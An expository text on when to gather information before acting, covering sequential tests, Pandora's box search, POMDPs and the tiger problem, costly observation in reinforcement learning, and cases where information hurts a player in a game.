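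More certainty costs surprisingly little. Waiting for a lead of four cuts the error from 1.5% to 0.4%, and takes 6.6 tests on average instead of 4.8. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, gives the usual approximation for the number of observations a sequential test needs:

log(1/error) / divergence

The divergence measures how much evidence one observation provides on average. For an 80% test it is 0.83 nats, so reaching an error of 1.5% takes about 5.0 tests. For a 60% test it is only 0.08 nats, and reaching the same error takes about 51 tests.

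Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test needs fewer observations on average than this kind of test if its error probabilities are no higher under either hypothesis. This holds whichever hypothesis is true.

The proof assigns a loss to each observation and to each kind of mistake. For any prior, these losses can be chosen so that Wald's test has the lowest expected total loss. If another test erred no more often but needed fewer observations on average, its expected total loss would be lower, which is a contradiction. The argument works even when the prior puts nearly all its probability on one hypothesis, so the result holds under each hypothesis separately.

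Pabbaraju and colleagues found a more elementary proof for a coin that favours heads or tails by the same known amount. They draw each possible count of heads and tails as a square on a grid, and colour the squares where a policy stops. They then turn any policy into the rule "stop at a fixed lead" through a series of small changes. One of these changes raises the combined penalty for errors and tosses by as little as they like, and the others don't raise it at all.

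### Choosing how sure to be

How often the observer should be willing to err depends on what mistakes and observations cost. Wald's theorem doesn't determine this, but the Bayesian version takes those costs into account. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, start with a prior, a loss for each wrong act and a cost of sampling, and characterise the best rule for stopping and acting. They allow more than two acts and give explicit solutions for two acts with a constant cost per observation. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* notes that they worked by backward induction, anticipating the methods Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s.

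In the example with even odds and 80% tests, stopping at a lead of two has the lowest total cost if a mistake costs between about 14 and 44 times as much as a test. If a mistake costs between about 44 and 154 times as much, a lead of three is best.

Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that researchers who compare simulated designs have neglected this approach. Reviews of that field usually describe procedures that fix the acceptable error and try to minimise sampling, and procedures that fix the budget and try to minimise error. Chick and colleagues add a third kind, which minimises the sum of the sampling cost and the expected loss from a wrong choice. Researchers then don't have to decide whether a 5% error rate suits both an observation that costs a fraction of a cent and one that costs $100,000, because the calculation determines the rate.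 The prospector, for example, should accept errors 20% of the time when surveys cost 5 and 5.9% of the time when they cost 2.5.

The reason for stopping doesn't affect what a Bayesian should do next. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, lists this as a long-term implication of the 1949 paper. Someone who has seen four positive test results and one negative should hold the same belief whether she had planned on five tests or stopped because positives outnumbered negatives by three.

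### Looking only one step ahead

Using Heckerman and colleagues' myopic rule, which values each observation as if a decision had to follow at once, can mean stopping much too early. Its appeal is that solving the full problem can be laborious.

Suppose a mistake costs as much as 100 tests. From even odds, a single 80% test cuts the expected loss from 50 to 20, so it is well worth its cost of 1. If the result is positive, the belief in oil rises to 0.8, and a second test would move it to either 0.94 or 0.5. At 0.5, neither act is better than the other, so the second test could not improve the decision on its own, and the myopic rule stops. It would stop here at any test cost above zero. The rule's total cost averages 21, with 20 for mistakes and 1 for the test. Waiting until one result leads the other by three costs only 6.4 on average.

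Looking two steps ahead helps, but not enough. At a lead of two, two more tests could at worst bring the observer back to even odds, so this rule also gives no reason to continue, and its average cost is 8.8. The observer has to consider at least three more tests to see the value of going beyond a lead of two.

The prospector, who would likewise stop after one survey at 2.5, could expect only 15.9 instead of 19.2.

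One-step look-ahead does give the right answer in some problems. If it implies stopping now, and would still imply stopping after any further results, then a longer plan cannot be worthwhile either, because the last observation in the plan would not be worth making, and nor would the one before it. The tests do not meet this condition. At a lead of one, the rule implies stopping, but a contrary result would return the observer to even odds, where the rule implies testing again.

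### Which box to open first

Sometimes an agent has to decide where to look as well as when to stop. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, describes a searcher called Pandora who faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probability of each prize it might contain. She opens boxes one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found. The boxes could be job offers, shops with different prices, or competing technologies a company could develop.

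Weitzman gives each box an index, which he calls its reservation price. If there is no delay, the index is the number z that solves

cost of opening = expected amount by which the prize exceeds z

where prizes below z count as zero. If Pandora already had a prize of exactly z, she would be indifferent between keeping it and opening that one box before stopping. The best policy is to open the box with the highest index first, then the next highest, and to stop once the best prize so far exceeds the index of every closed box.

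For example, suppose box A costs 10 to open and contains 100 with probability 0.5, while box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2. Otherwise they are empty. The indices are

A: 10 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 80

B: 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140

On its own, A has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, and B has one of only 0.2 × 240 − 20 = 28. But Pandora should open B first. If she finds the 240 she stops, and otherwise she opens A:

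B first: −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 40 = 60

If she opens A first, she should open B next whatever she finds, because even a prize of 100 is below B's index. With 100 in hand, opening B is worth −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 100 = 108, and with nothing it is worth 28:

A first: −10 + 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 28 = 58

Either way, she ends up with the same prize. But if she starts with B, she has a 20% chance of not having to pay 10 to open A, which saves her 2 on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case in the same way. In Weitzman's own example, one technology is cheaper and faster to develop than the other, and has a higher average return, a higher minimum return and less variation. The company should still develop the other one first, because it might produce a very large saving that would end the search early. This order has an expected value of 56.3, compared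 with 55.9 for the reverse.

The index therefore doesn't depend on how bad the poor prizes are. A box that contains 0 or 240 has the same index as one that contains 50 or 240 with the same probabilities and cost, because neither 0 nor 50 would be a reason to stop. Greater spread among the high prizes raises the index, so risky boxes tend to come early. If the possible prize is the same in every box, the rule is to open the one with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. This is also the standard advice for finding a lost object.

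Each index depends on only one box, so Pandora doesn't have to work out what she might do after opening it. To decide when to stop, she needs to look only one step ahead, because she never loses a prize she has found and opening one box tells her nothing about the others. The gain from opening any particular box therefore never rises as she goes on. But looking one step ahead is not enough to choose the order, because if she picked the box with the larger immediate gain, she would wrongly start with A.

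Another way to see why the rule works is to imagine a backer who pays to open each box and, if Pandora takes that box's prize, keeps any amount above the index. By the definition of the index, the backer breaks even on average as long as Pandora always takes a prize that exceeds its box's index, as the rule has her do. For Pandora, A is then a free box with a 50% chance of 80, and B is a free box with a 20% chance of 140. The expected value of the better prize is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 80 = 60, as before. Any other policy can only leave the backer with a loss, so Pandora can't expect more than 60 without taking money from the backer.

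### What the rules assume

Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize." If Pandora may open only one of the two boxes, she should choose A, which is worth more on its own. Doval (2017) shows in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that both the order and the stopping rule can change if she may take a box without opening it. In the example, she could open B and, if it is empty, take A unopened for an expected 50. She could also open A first and take B unopened if A is empty. Both plans are worth 68, so opening B first no longer has an advantage.

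The costs also have to be known, although if they vary at random, independently of everything else, Pandora can use their averages. The assumption that the prizes are independent is harder to drop. If opening one box reveals something about another, a box may be worth opening early for that information alone, and Weitzman thought it would be difficult to capture this in a simple rule. Adam (1999) later showed in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices still give the best policy for a large class of ways of learning about the alternatives during the search.

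Wald's test is only as reliable as the accuracy figure it uses. Someone who believes her tests are 80% accurate, and stops when one answer leads by three results, expects to be wrong 1.5% of the time. If the tests are really 60% accurate, she will be wrong 23% of the time. If they are pure noise, she will still reach a lead of three, after nine tests on average, and will be just as confident. A long run of mixed results is some warning that her tests are less accurate than she believes, since tests that are 80% accurate seldom produce one.

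When errors are not independent, there may be no such warning. If the prospector's surveys all use the same faulty map of the rock, the second and third will repeat the first. He will reach a lead of three after only three surveys and be wrong 20% of the time.

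## Looking and acting by turns while the world changes

The prospector could order one survey after another because the oil stayed where it was, but many agents face a state that changes. A patient's infection gets better or worse between blood tests, partly because of the treatment, and a robot becomes less sure of its position as it moves. Such an agent has to alternate between looking and acting, and what it learned earlier may no longer be true.

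### Planning on a belief

The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six things:

1. the possible states of the world
2. the actions open to the agent
3. the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
4. the expected payoff of each action in each state
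5. the signals the agent can receive
6. the probability of each signal, given the action and the state it leads to

The agent never sees the state directly. It tries to maximise its total payoff, usually discounting later payoffs. The state changes at random or because of the agent's own actions, not because an opponent is trying to avoid being seen.

After each step, the agent revises its belief in two stages. It works out where its action may have taken the state, and then applies Bayes' rule to the signal:

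new belief in s′ ∝ P(signal | s′, action) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × (old belief in s)

The sum is over the possible old states s, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent divides by the total to make its new beliefs add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is its goal. It can recognise the goal, but the other squares all look the same. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and goes west otherwise, and if a wall is in the way it stays put. It starts with a belief of 1/3 in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and doesn't find the goal, these beliefs become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the same thing happens again, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although every square it has seen looks the same, it now has good reason to think it is in square 4, past the goal.

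The belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. Two robots with the same belief therefore have the same prospects, even if they reached it by different routes, and neither needs to remember its route. This lets us treat a POMDP as a problem in which the agent can see the state perfectly, except that the "state" is now its own belief. The Bellman equation becomes

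V(belief) = max over actions of {expected payoff + d × expected V(new belief)}

where d is the discount factor. As in a decision tree, looking needs no special rule. An action that only produces a signal is worth taking if it leads to beliefs from which the agent can expect to do better.

The equation is very hard to solve. Even with two states, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1. For a fixed number of steps, the number of plans to compare is finite but grows very quickly, because each plan has to name an action for every possible sequence of signals. With three actions and two signals, there are 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Algorithms can discard most of them, but no known algorithm avoids this growth in every case. Finding the best plan for a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a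 computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Kaelbling and colleagues' exact method became impractical at about 15 states. They found a very good plan for a robot in a hallway with 89 states by approximating the value function V and concentrating on the beliefs that the agent often reaches.

### The tiger problem

The best-known POMDP has only two states. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which takes away 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

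We start with a simple version in which the problem ends when the agent opens a door, and there is no discounting. Opening a door at once is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Each time the agent listens, the odds are multiplied or divided by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so, as in Wald's test, the agent only has to track how many more observations favor one side than the other.

| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of hearings | Expected payoff if listening costs 1 | Expected payoff if listening costs 2 |
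|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.50 | −8.50 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 3.99 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 5.16 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 4.19 | −1.51 |

Waiting for a lead of three instead of two takes 1.55 more hearings on average and avoids an expected loss of 2.72. The extra wait is worthwhile when each hearing costs 1 but not when it costs 2.

In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the problem repeats. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random and the agent starts again, with later payoffs discounted. Listening still subtracts 1 from the payoff, but it now also delays every later reward, so the best plan is to open a door at a lead of two. A rough check is to divide each plan's payoff by the number of steps it takes, including opening the door. A lead of two earns 1.08 per step and a lead of three earns 0.98. If the agent hears correctly only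 65% of the time, each hearing is less informative, and the agent should wait for a lead of five.

A deadline changes the plan again. With two steps left, the agent should listen first and open a door on the last step, even if it is already fairly sure where the tiger is. If it opened a door at once, the tiger would move and the agent would have no time to find it again, so it loses nothing by waiting.

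### Rules of thumb

Exact planning is seldom possible, so engineers use simpler rules to decide when a belief is good enough to act on. *Acting under Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996), for example, compared several ways of steering a robot, in simulation and on a real robot. The one-door tiger problem is small enough for us to compare some common rules with the best plan.

| Rule | When the agent opens a door | Payoff if listening costs 1 | Payoff if listening costs 2 |
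|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest state | At once | −45 | −45 |
| Listen if the next hearing alone is worth its fee | After one hearing | −7.50 | −8.50 |
| Listen if entropy is above 0.1 bits | At a lead of three | 5.16 | 0.92 |
| QMDP | At a lead of three | 5.16 | 0.92 |
| Best plan | At a lead of three (cost 1) or two (cost 2) | 5.16 | 1.31 |

An agent that acts on the most likely state does whatever would be best if that state were certain. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm or are soon corrected. But an agent that is certain has no reason to look, so one that follows this rule never chooses to listen. Even if it were given one hearing, it would then open a door with a belief of 0.85 in the most likely state, for an expected payoff of −6.5.

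The second rule in the table is the myopic one from earlier sections. It again stops too soon, because a second hearing by itself could not improve the choice.

Another rule is to look whenever the entropy of the belief is above some threshold. With two states, this amounts to a threshold on the belief, so an engineer can tune it to give the best plan for any one set of payoffs. But the threshold stays the same when the payoffs change. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1 instead of 100, the best plan would be to open a door after a single hearing, for an expected payoff of 7.35. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 bits would still wait for a lead of three, for an expected payoff of 5.70.

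With more states, two beliefs can have the same entropy and call for different actions. The robot in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* plans using its position, its heading and the entropy of its estimate, which is four numbers instead of a whole probability distribution. This makes planning much easier but loses information. A robot equally likely to be at either of two spots a metre apart has one bit of entropy, and so does a robot equally likely to be on either of two floors of a building. The first can probably carry on, but the second may deliver a parcel to the wrong office.

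Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced a subtler rule, QMDP, in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The agent calculates the value of each action in each state, assuming it will see the state from the next step onwards. It then averages these values over its current belief and picks the action with the highest average.

In the tiger problem, if the agent gives probability p to the tiger being on the left, opening the door on the right is worth 110p − 100. Listening is worth −1 + 10 = 9, because the agent assumes that it will know where the tiger is afterwards. It therefore listens until it is more than 99.1% sure, which requires hearing the tiger on one side three more times than on the other. This happens to be the best plan when listening has a reward of −1.

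The success is an accident, because QMDP assigns no value to what the agent hears and would value any other delay in the same way. If the agent could also cover its ears for a step, for a reward of −0.5, QMDP would value that at 9.5 and rank it above listening. The agent would learn nothing, so it would repeat that choice forever. When looking is an optional addition to another action, QMDP never chooses it if it lowers the reward, because QMDP assumes the agent will know the state at the next step anyway.

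Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that QMDP cannot produce actions taken to gain information, but add that it can work surprisingly well. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* found that several simple methods came close to the best policy, although only on extremely small problems. QMDP is most likely to do well when the agent learns enough from its ordinary actions, for example, when a robot sees the walls as it drives past.

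### Buying a look at the state

In many real problems, looking is optional. A doctor in intensive care can give a drug with or without ordering a blood test, and a phone app can make a suggestion with or without switching on a sensor. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) formalised such problems as action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision processes, or ACNO-MDPs. This is the fixed-fee model from earlier sections, in which the agent can choose at each step to learn the new state exactly for a fixed fee.

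Nam and colleagues acknowledge that Zubek, Dietterich and others had already studied agents that choose both how to act and when to observe. Their own contribution includes a learning guarantee for a method they call observe-then-plan. The agent first observes every step, accepting the penalty for each observation, and counts how often each action leads from one state to another. It then uses these counts to plan when to observe. Nam and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this method needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode. Gao and colleagues later proved a similar guarantee.

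They tested it on a simulated patient with sepsis. The patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose define 720 states, and the agent can turn antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and a ventilator on or off. The reward is 1 for discharge, 0 for death and 0.25 for any other step. The table shows each method's average discounted reward, minus fees, after 2,000 training episodes.

| Method | Fee of 0.1 | Fee of 0.05 |
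|---|---|---|
| Observe-then-plan | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| Learn and plan at the same time | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| General-purpose neural network | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Always observe | 0.492 | 0.638 |

Observe-then-plan did best, and halving the fee did not clearly change its result. But the other methods earned less than 0.693, which any policy earns if it merely keeps the patient alive and in hospital for all five steps of an episode. The averages also leave out the 1,000 episodes that observe-then-plan spent exploring, when it was charged the fee for looking at every step. In a hospital, those episodes would involve real patients, and Nam and colleagues accept that such exploration may be unethical.

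Krale and colleagues developed their act-then-measure rule for the same model. The agent first chooses a control action as QMDP would, ignoring its uncertainty about future states. It then works out whether to pay to see the result. If c is the fee and b′ is what the agent will believe after the action if it doesn't look, then

measuring value = −c + d × {Σ b′(s) × max Q(s, a) − max Σ b′(s) × Q(s, a)}

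where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s if the agent can see every later state for free. The part in braces is once again an expected maximum minus a maximum expectation, and the agent looks if the total is positive. For example, suppose an action leads to one room with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the agent then earns 1 if it makes the right move for the room it is in. If it looks, it is sure of the 1. If it doesn't, it makes the right move for the likelier room and expects 0.8. Without discounting, the measuring value is 0.2 − c.

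The rule is much faster than full planning because the agent never compares control actions by how much uncertainty they will leave, but this can also make it choose a worse action. Suppose a safe action earns 9, and a risky one leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. In each room a different move earns 10, and the wrong move earns nothing. Looking reduces the payoff by 3. The agent picks the risky action because 10 is more than 9. A look would then raise its expected payoff from 5 to 10, before subtracting the 3, so it looks and ends up with 7, when the safe action would have earned it 9.

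Krale and colleagues prove a limit on such losses. An agent that looked at every step could do as well as one that sees everything for free, apart from the fees. Act-then-measure skips a look only when it estimates that skipping would lose less than the fee, so its total loss is no more than the fees for looking at every step. This guarantee becomes weaker as the fee rises. Krale, Simão and colleagues (2024) later studied the case where the agent is also unsure of the transition probabilities, in *Robust Active Measuring Under Model Uncertainty*.

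An agent can't always choose exactly when it sees the state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) assume that each action has its own probability of revealing the state it leads to. One of their examples is a doctor choosing between an invasive but accurate test and a safer, less informative one. The ACNO-MDP is the special case in which the agent either gives up some reward to take an action that always reveals the state or takes an action that never does.

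Between observations, the agent's belief depends only on the last state it saw and what it has done since. Each time it sees the state, it can therefore start afresh and choose a sequence of actions to follow until the next observation. An agent in a general POMDP cannot start afresh in this way, which is one reason general POMDPs are harder to learn. Ryabchenko and Mou use these fresh starts in a learning algorithm for environments whose transition probabilities and rewards are linear in a set of features. As the agent gains experience, its shortfall in reward grows at the same rate as is known for agents that see every state. However, they measure the shortfall against the best policy with the same limited observations, so an agent that rarely sees the state may still collect much less reward than one that always sees it.

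### Measuring a wheat field

A farmer can choose which things to measure, and some measurements cost far more than others. *To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) presents a test environment that includes both the choice and the unequal costs, built around WOFOST, an established simulator of crop growth.

The agent manages a field of winter wheat in the Netherlands for 47 weeks, from sowing to harvest. Each week it applies between 0 and 60 kg of nitrogen fertiliser per hectare, up to a total of 200 kg, and chooses what to measure. It always knows the weather and the crop's stage of development, which a farmer could see by walking past. Its payoff, in kilograms of wheat, is the weight of the grain minus 2 for each kilogram of nitrogen, 10 for each trip to apply it, and the price of any measurements.

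The researchers trained the agent on the odd years from 1990 to 2022 and tested it on the even ones, repeating the experiment ten times. They varied the soil's initial moisture and nitrogen so that the agent couldn't memorise them. They also offered it useless random numbers to see whether it would learn not to buy them. The table shows how many times a year the agent took each measurement under three sets of prices.

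| Measurement | Realistic price | Times a year if free | If everything costs 10 | At realistic prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 5 | 23.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Soil moisture | 5 | 25.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 | 19.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Weight of the plants above ground | 25 | 24.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Random number | 10 | 23.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

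When measurements were free, the agent took each of them about half the time, including the random number. At realistic prices it mostly bought the two cheapest, and it bought the random number about as rarely as the plants' weight, which cost two and a half times as much. It usually began measuring around flowering, an important stage for grain. In a year with a cold winter and late leaf development, it measured and fertilised later.

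The median yield was 7.86 tonnes per hectare when measurements were free, 7.59 when each cost 10, and 7.46 at realistic prices. When each cost 60, the agent almost stopped measuring and the median fell to 6.63. A fixed schedule of three equal doses of fertiliser, with no measurements, produced 7.30.

At realistic prices, the agent's median yield was 160 kg above that of the fixed schedule. The figures in the table imply that measurements cost the equivalent of about 77 kg of that gain, and the confidence intervals for the two yields overlap widely. The clearest benefit seems to be greater reliability than an agent trained without any measurements of the crop or soil. The middle half of yields spanned 1.09 tonnes for the measuring agent at realistic prices and 3.82 tonnes for the other. The fixed schedule had the same 1.09-tonne spread without using measurements, so much of the other agent's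 spread must come from poor learning rather than a lack of information that every farmer needs.

Baja and colleagues also assume that measurements are exact, do no damage and give immediate results, though a real soil sample has to go to a laboratory. Their simulation has no pests or diseases. The researchers plan to test the system in real fields.

### Why a trained agent keeps looking

The wheat agent continued to measure after its training was over. Gao and colleagues explain that if only the payoffs are hidden, and they are fixed, an agent's estimates of them improve until it has no reason to check again. But if the state is hidden and changes at random, an agent can know the probability of every change and still not know which changes have happened. Krale and colleagues found that an earlier method, AMRL-Q, stops measuring once it is trained. That does no harm if the agent can predict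 exactly what its actions will do, but it is a mistake if chance affects the outcome.

Suppose the prospector has struck oil, and his well is in one of two conditions that need different pump settings. The right setting earns him 1 a week and the wrong one earns nothing. He is paid only at the end of the year, so he can't infer the well's condition from his income. An inspection costs 1 and reveals the well's condition for that week. Each week the well switches to the other condition with probability q, which he knows.

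If he sees the well's condition and then doesn't inspect it for n weeks, the chance that it is still in that condition is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1, this is 0.9 after one week, 0.82 after two and 0.66 after five. It gradually approaches 0.5, where he might as well toss a coin. If he inspects every n weeks, his average weekly income after fees is

0.5 + {[1 − (1 − 2q)ⁿ] / 4q − 1} / n

| Chance of a change each week | Best time between inspections | Average weekly income |
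|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 weeks | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 8 weeks | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 6 weeks | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | He never inspects | 0.50 |

If the well never changed, one inspection would be enough. The prospector already knows how the well behaves, so he inspects it only to keep his belief about its current state up to date.

The simpler rules also undervalue inspections in this example. An inspection can add at most 0.5 to his income in the week he makes it, which is less than its fee. If he followed the one-step rule, he would never inspect, and at q = 0.1 he would earn 0.50 a week instead of 0.64. Act-then-measure has the same flaw here, because its measuring value includes only the benefit to his next pump setting, while the inspection also helps him choose later ones.

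One inspection can add at most 1/(4q) to his income over all the weeks that follow. This limit is 25 if q is 0.01 and 2.5 if q is 0.1. If q is above 0.25, the limit is less than the fee, so the well changes too quickly for an inspection to be worth making.

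## When being better informed hurts in a game

The prospector's well changed condition at random, whether or not he inspected it, but a rival may change her plans when she learns that he has inspected it. In a game, free and accurate information can leave a player worse off because the other players know he has it, even if they never interfere with his efforts to get it.

### Osborne's game

The economist Martin Osborne constructed a small game in which being better informed hurts a player, and Wheeler analyses it in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. The two players, Row and Column, move at the same time. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left, Middle or Right. There are two equally likely states. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff and then Column's, and e is a number between 0 and 1/2.

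| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 2e | 1, 0 | 1, 3e |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 2e | 1, 3e | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows the state. If Row plays Bottom, Left gives Column a payoff of 2, while Middle and Right each give him 3 half the time, an average of 1.5. If Row plays Top, Left gives him 2e and the others average 1.5e. Column therefore plays Left whatever he expects Row to do. Row can work this out, and against Left she gets 2 from Bottom and 1 from Top, so she plays Bottom. Both players get 2. Bottom and Left form the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

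Now suppose Column learns the state. Row doesn't, but she knows that he has.

1. In state 1, Right pays Column more than Left does, whatever Row plays (3 against 2, or 3e against 2e). In state 2, the same is true of Middle. Column will therefore never play Left.
2. Row gets 0 from Bottom against either Middle or Right, and 1 from Top. She plays Top.
3. Column gets 3e, which is less than 1.5.

If e is 0.1 and Column learns the state, Column's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3 and Row's falls from 2 to 1, so both players would rather Column didn't learn it.

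Osborne points out that someone deciding alone can always ignore extra information. Column can't do this convincingly, because if Row believed that he would ignore what he knew, she would play Bottom, and he would then do better to use the information and get 3.

Good's theorem fails here because Column's payoff depends on what Row does as well as on the state. The theorem's calculation holds Row's choice fixed. With Row at Bottom, the information would raise Column's payoff from 2 to 3, a gain of 1. But if Column chooses to learn, the probability that Row plays Bottom falls from 1 to 0. This violates act-state independence, which the theorem assumes. With e at 0.1, Row's response lowers Column's payoff by 2.7, so learning leaves him 1.7 worse off.

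### Open and secret looking

The loss depends on Row knowing that Column has looked. If Column learned the state while Row was sure he hadn't, she would still play Bottom, and he would get 3. Learning the state secretly therefore raises his payoff by 1, while learning it openly lowers it by 1.7.

*Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities* (Amir and Lazzati, 2016) studies secret information acquisition in games such as price competition between firms that are unsure of demand. When a firm secretly improves its information, its rivals can't respond to the change. Better information therefore can't lower the firm's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of the information, just as it can't for a single decision-maker. Amir and Lazzati think secrecy is a suitable assumption when nobody can verify how good a rival's information is, the players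 don't communicate, and they act soon after doing their research.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, disputes the claim that information can hurt a player. That claim usually rests on comparing the equilibria of two different games, one with an informed player and one without. Neyman argues that both situations should be part of one larger game, and proves that in such a game a player is never worse off when only their own information improves.

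Osborne's game can be extended in this way. Suppose chance determines whether Column learns the state, and Row knows only how likely it is. Bottom pays her 2 if he is uninformed and 0 if he is informed, so she plays it only if she thinks he is more likely to be uninformed. With e at 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Chance that Column is informed | Row plays | Column's payoff if informed | Column's payoff if uninformed |
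|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Bottom | 3 | 2 |
| Above 1/2 | Top | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In either row of the table, Column is better off informed, as Neyman's theorem implies. But he loses when the chance that he is informed rises above 1/2, even if he happens to be uninformed, because Row then believes he is probably informed. The information itself does no harm, but a player who can't get it without others finding out can still end up worse off.

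### Pure conflict and pure agreement

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Extra information can't hurt its holder in such a game, even if the opponent knows about it. Information gives a player new plans, and he can still follow any plan that ignores it, so it can't lower the highest expected payoff he can guarantee himself whatever his opponent does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both sides of a finite zero-sum game play well, each gets exactly the expected payoff it can guarantee, so the information can't lower the payoff the player should expect to get either.

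In Osborne's game, too, learning the state raises Column's guarantee, from 2e to 3e. But when he doesn't know the state, he gets 2, far more than his guarantee, because it is in Row's own interest to play Bottom. Once he knows it, she no longer has a reason to play Bottom. A player can lose in this way only if he is getting more than he could secure against a hostile opponent, which no player does in a zero-sum game.

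Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, extended the decision analysts' theory of information value to games of pure conflict. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, in *Positive value of information in games*, study the opposite extreme, games in which one outcome is best for everybody, and prove that all the players can benefit from more information in a general class of these games. The danger that better information will hurt lies between these extremes, where players have reasons both to cooperate and to take advantage of each other.

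### Scouts and soldiers

Even when information can't hurt, an opponent's reaction can limit its value. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, calculated this limit for a problem from the Dutch Ministry of Defence about drones that spot enemy troops on their way to a battlefield.

In their game, Red and Blue each send resources to a field. The larger force wins, and Blue wins ties. Each side can vary the amount it sends as long as the average stays within its budget, which is R for Red and B for Blue. With probability u, Blue sees how much Red has sent before committing his own resources. Red knows u but has to choose before anyone knows whether Blue will see her force. If both play as well as possible, Blue's chance of winning is

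B/R, if B/R is at most u

(u + B/R) / 2, if B/R is between u and 1

1 − (1 − u)² / (2(B/R − u)), if B/R is at least 1 and u is below 1

The middle formula is the easiest to explain. Red sends a random amount between 0 and 2R, with all amounts equally likely. If Blue sees her force, he can match it and win, using R on average. If he doesn't, he can send a random amount from the same range, which also uses R on average but wins only half the time. His budget lets him fight in a fraction B/R of battles. He fights and wins every battle in which he has seen Red's force, which is a fraction u. He also fights a fraction B/R − u without seeing her force and wins half of those. His total is u + (B/R − u)/2, which equals the formula.

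Once u reaches B/R, Blue is using everything he has in battles where he has seen Red's force. He can't fight any more of them, so better scouting adds nothing. Red also changes her strategy and sends exactly R every time, so Blue learns nothing new from seeing her force. The table shows Blue's chance of winning.

| Blue's resources relative to Red's | No scouts | Sees 25% of the time | Sees 50% | Sees 75% | Always sees |
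|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One half | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Double | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scouting can double a weaker Blue's chances, but it can't raise them above B/R. If Blue is at least as strong as Red, every improvement in scouting helps.

Brethouwer and colleagues also let Blue divide a budget between scouts and soldiers. If seeing everything would cost less than a force equal to Red's, he should buy some of both even with a small budget. If it would cost more, he should buy only soldiers until his budget is fairly large, and then cut back on soldiers to pay for scouts. These results assume that each increase in u costs the same, though the paper acknowledges that the last details about an enemy are usually the most expensive.

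A much cruder sensor, which gives only a yes-or-no signal depending on a threshold, can also help. In one numerical example in *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (2024), it raises its owner's payoff by about 13%, to 0.735. If the threshold is zero or very high, the signal is useless but does no harm.

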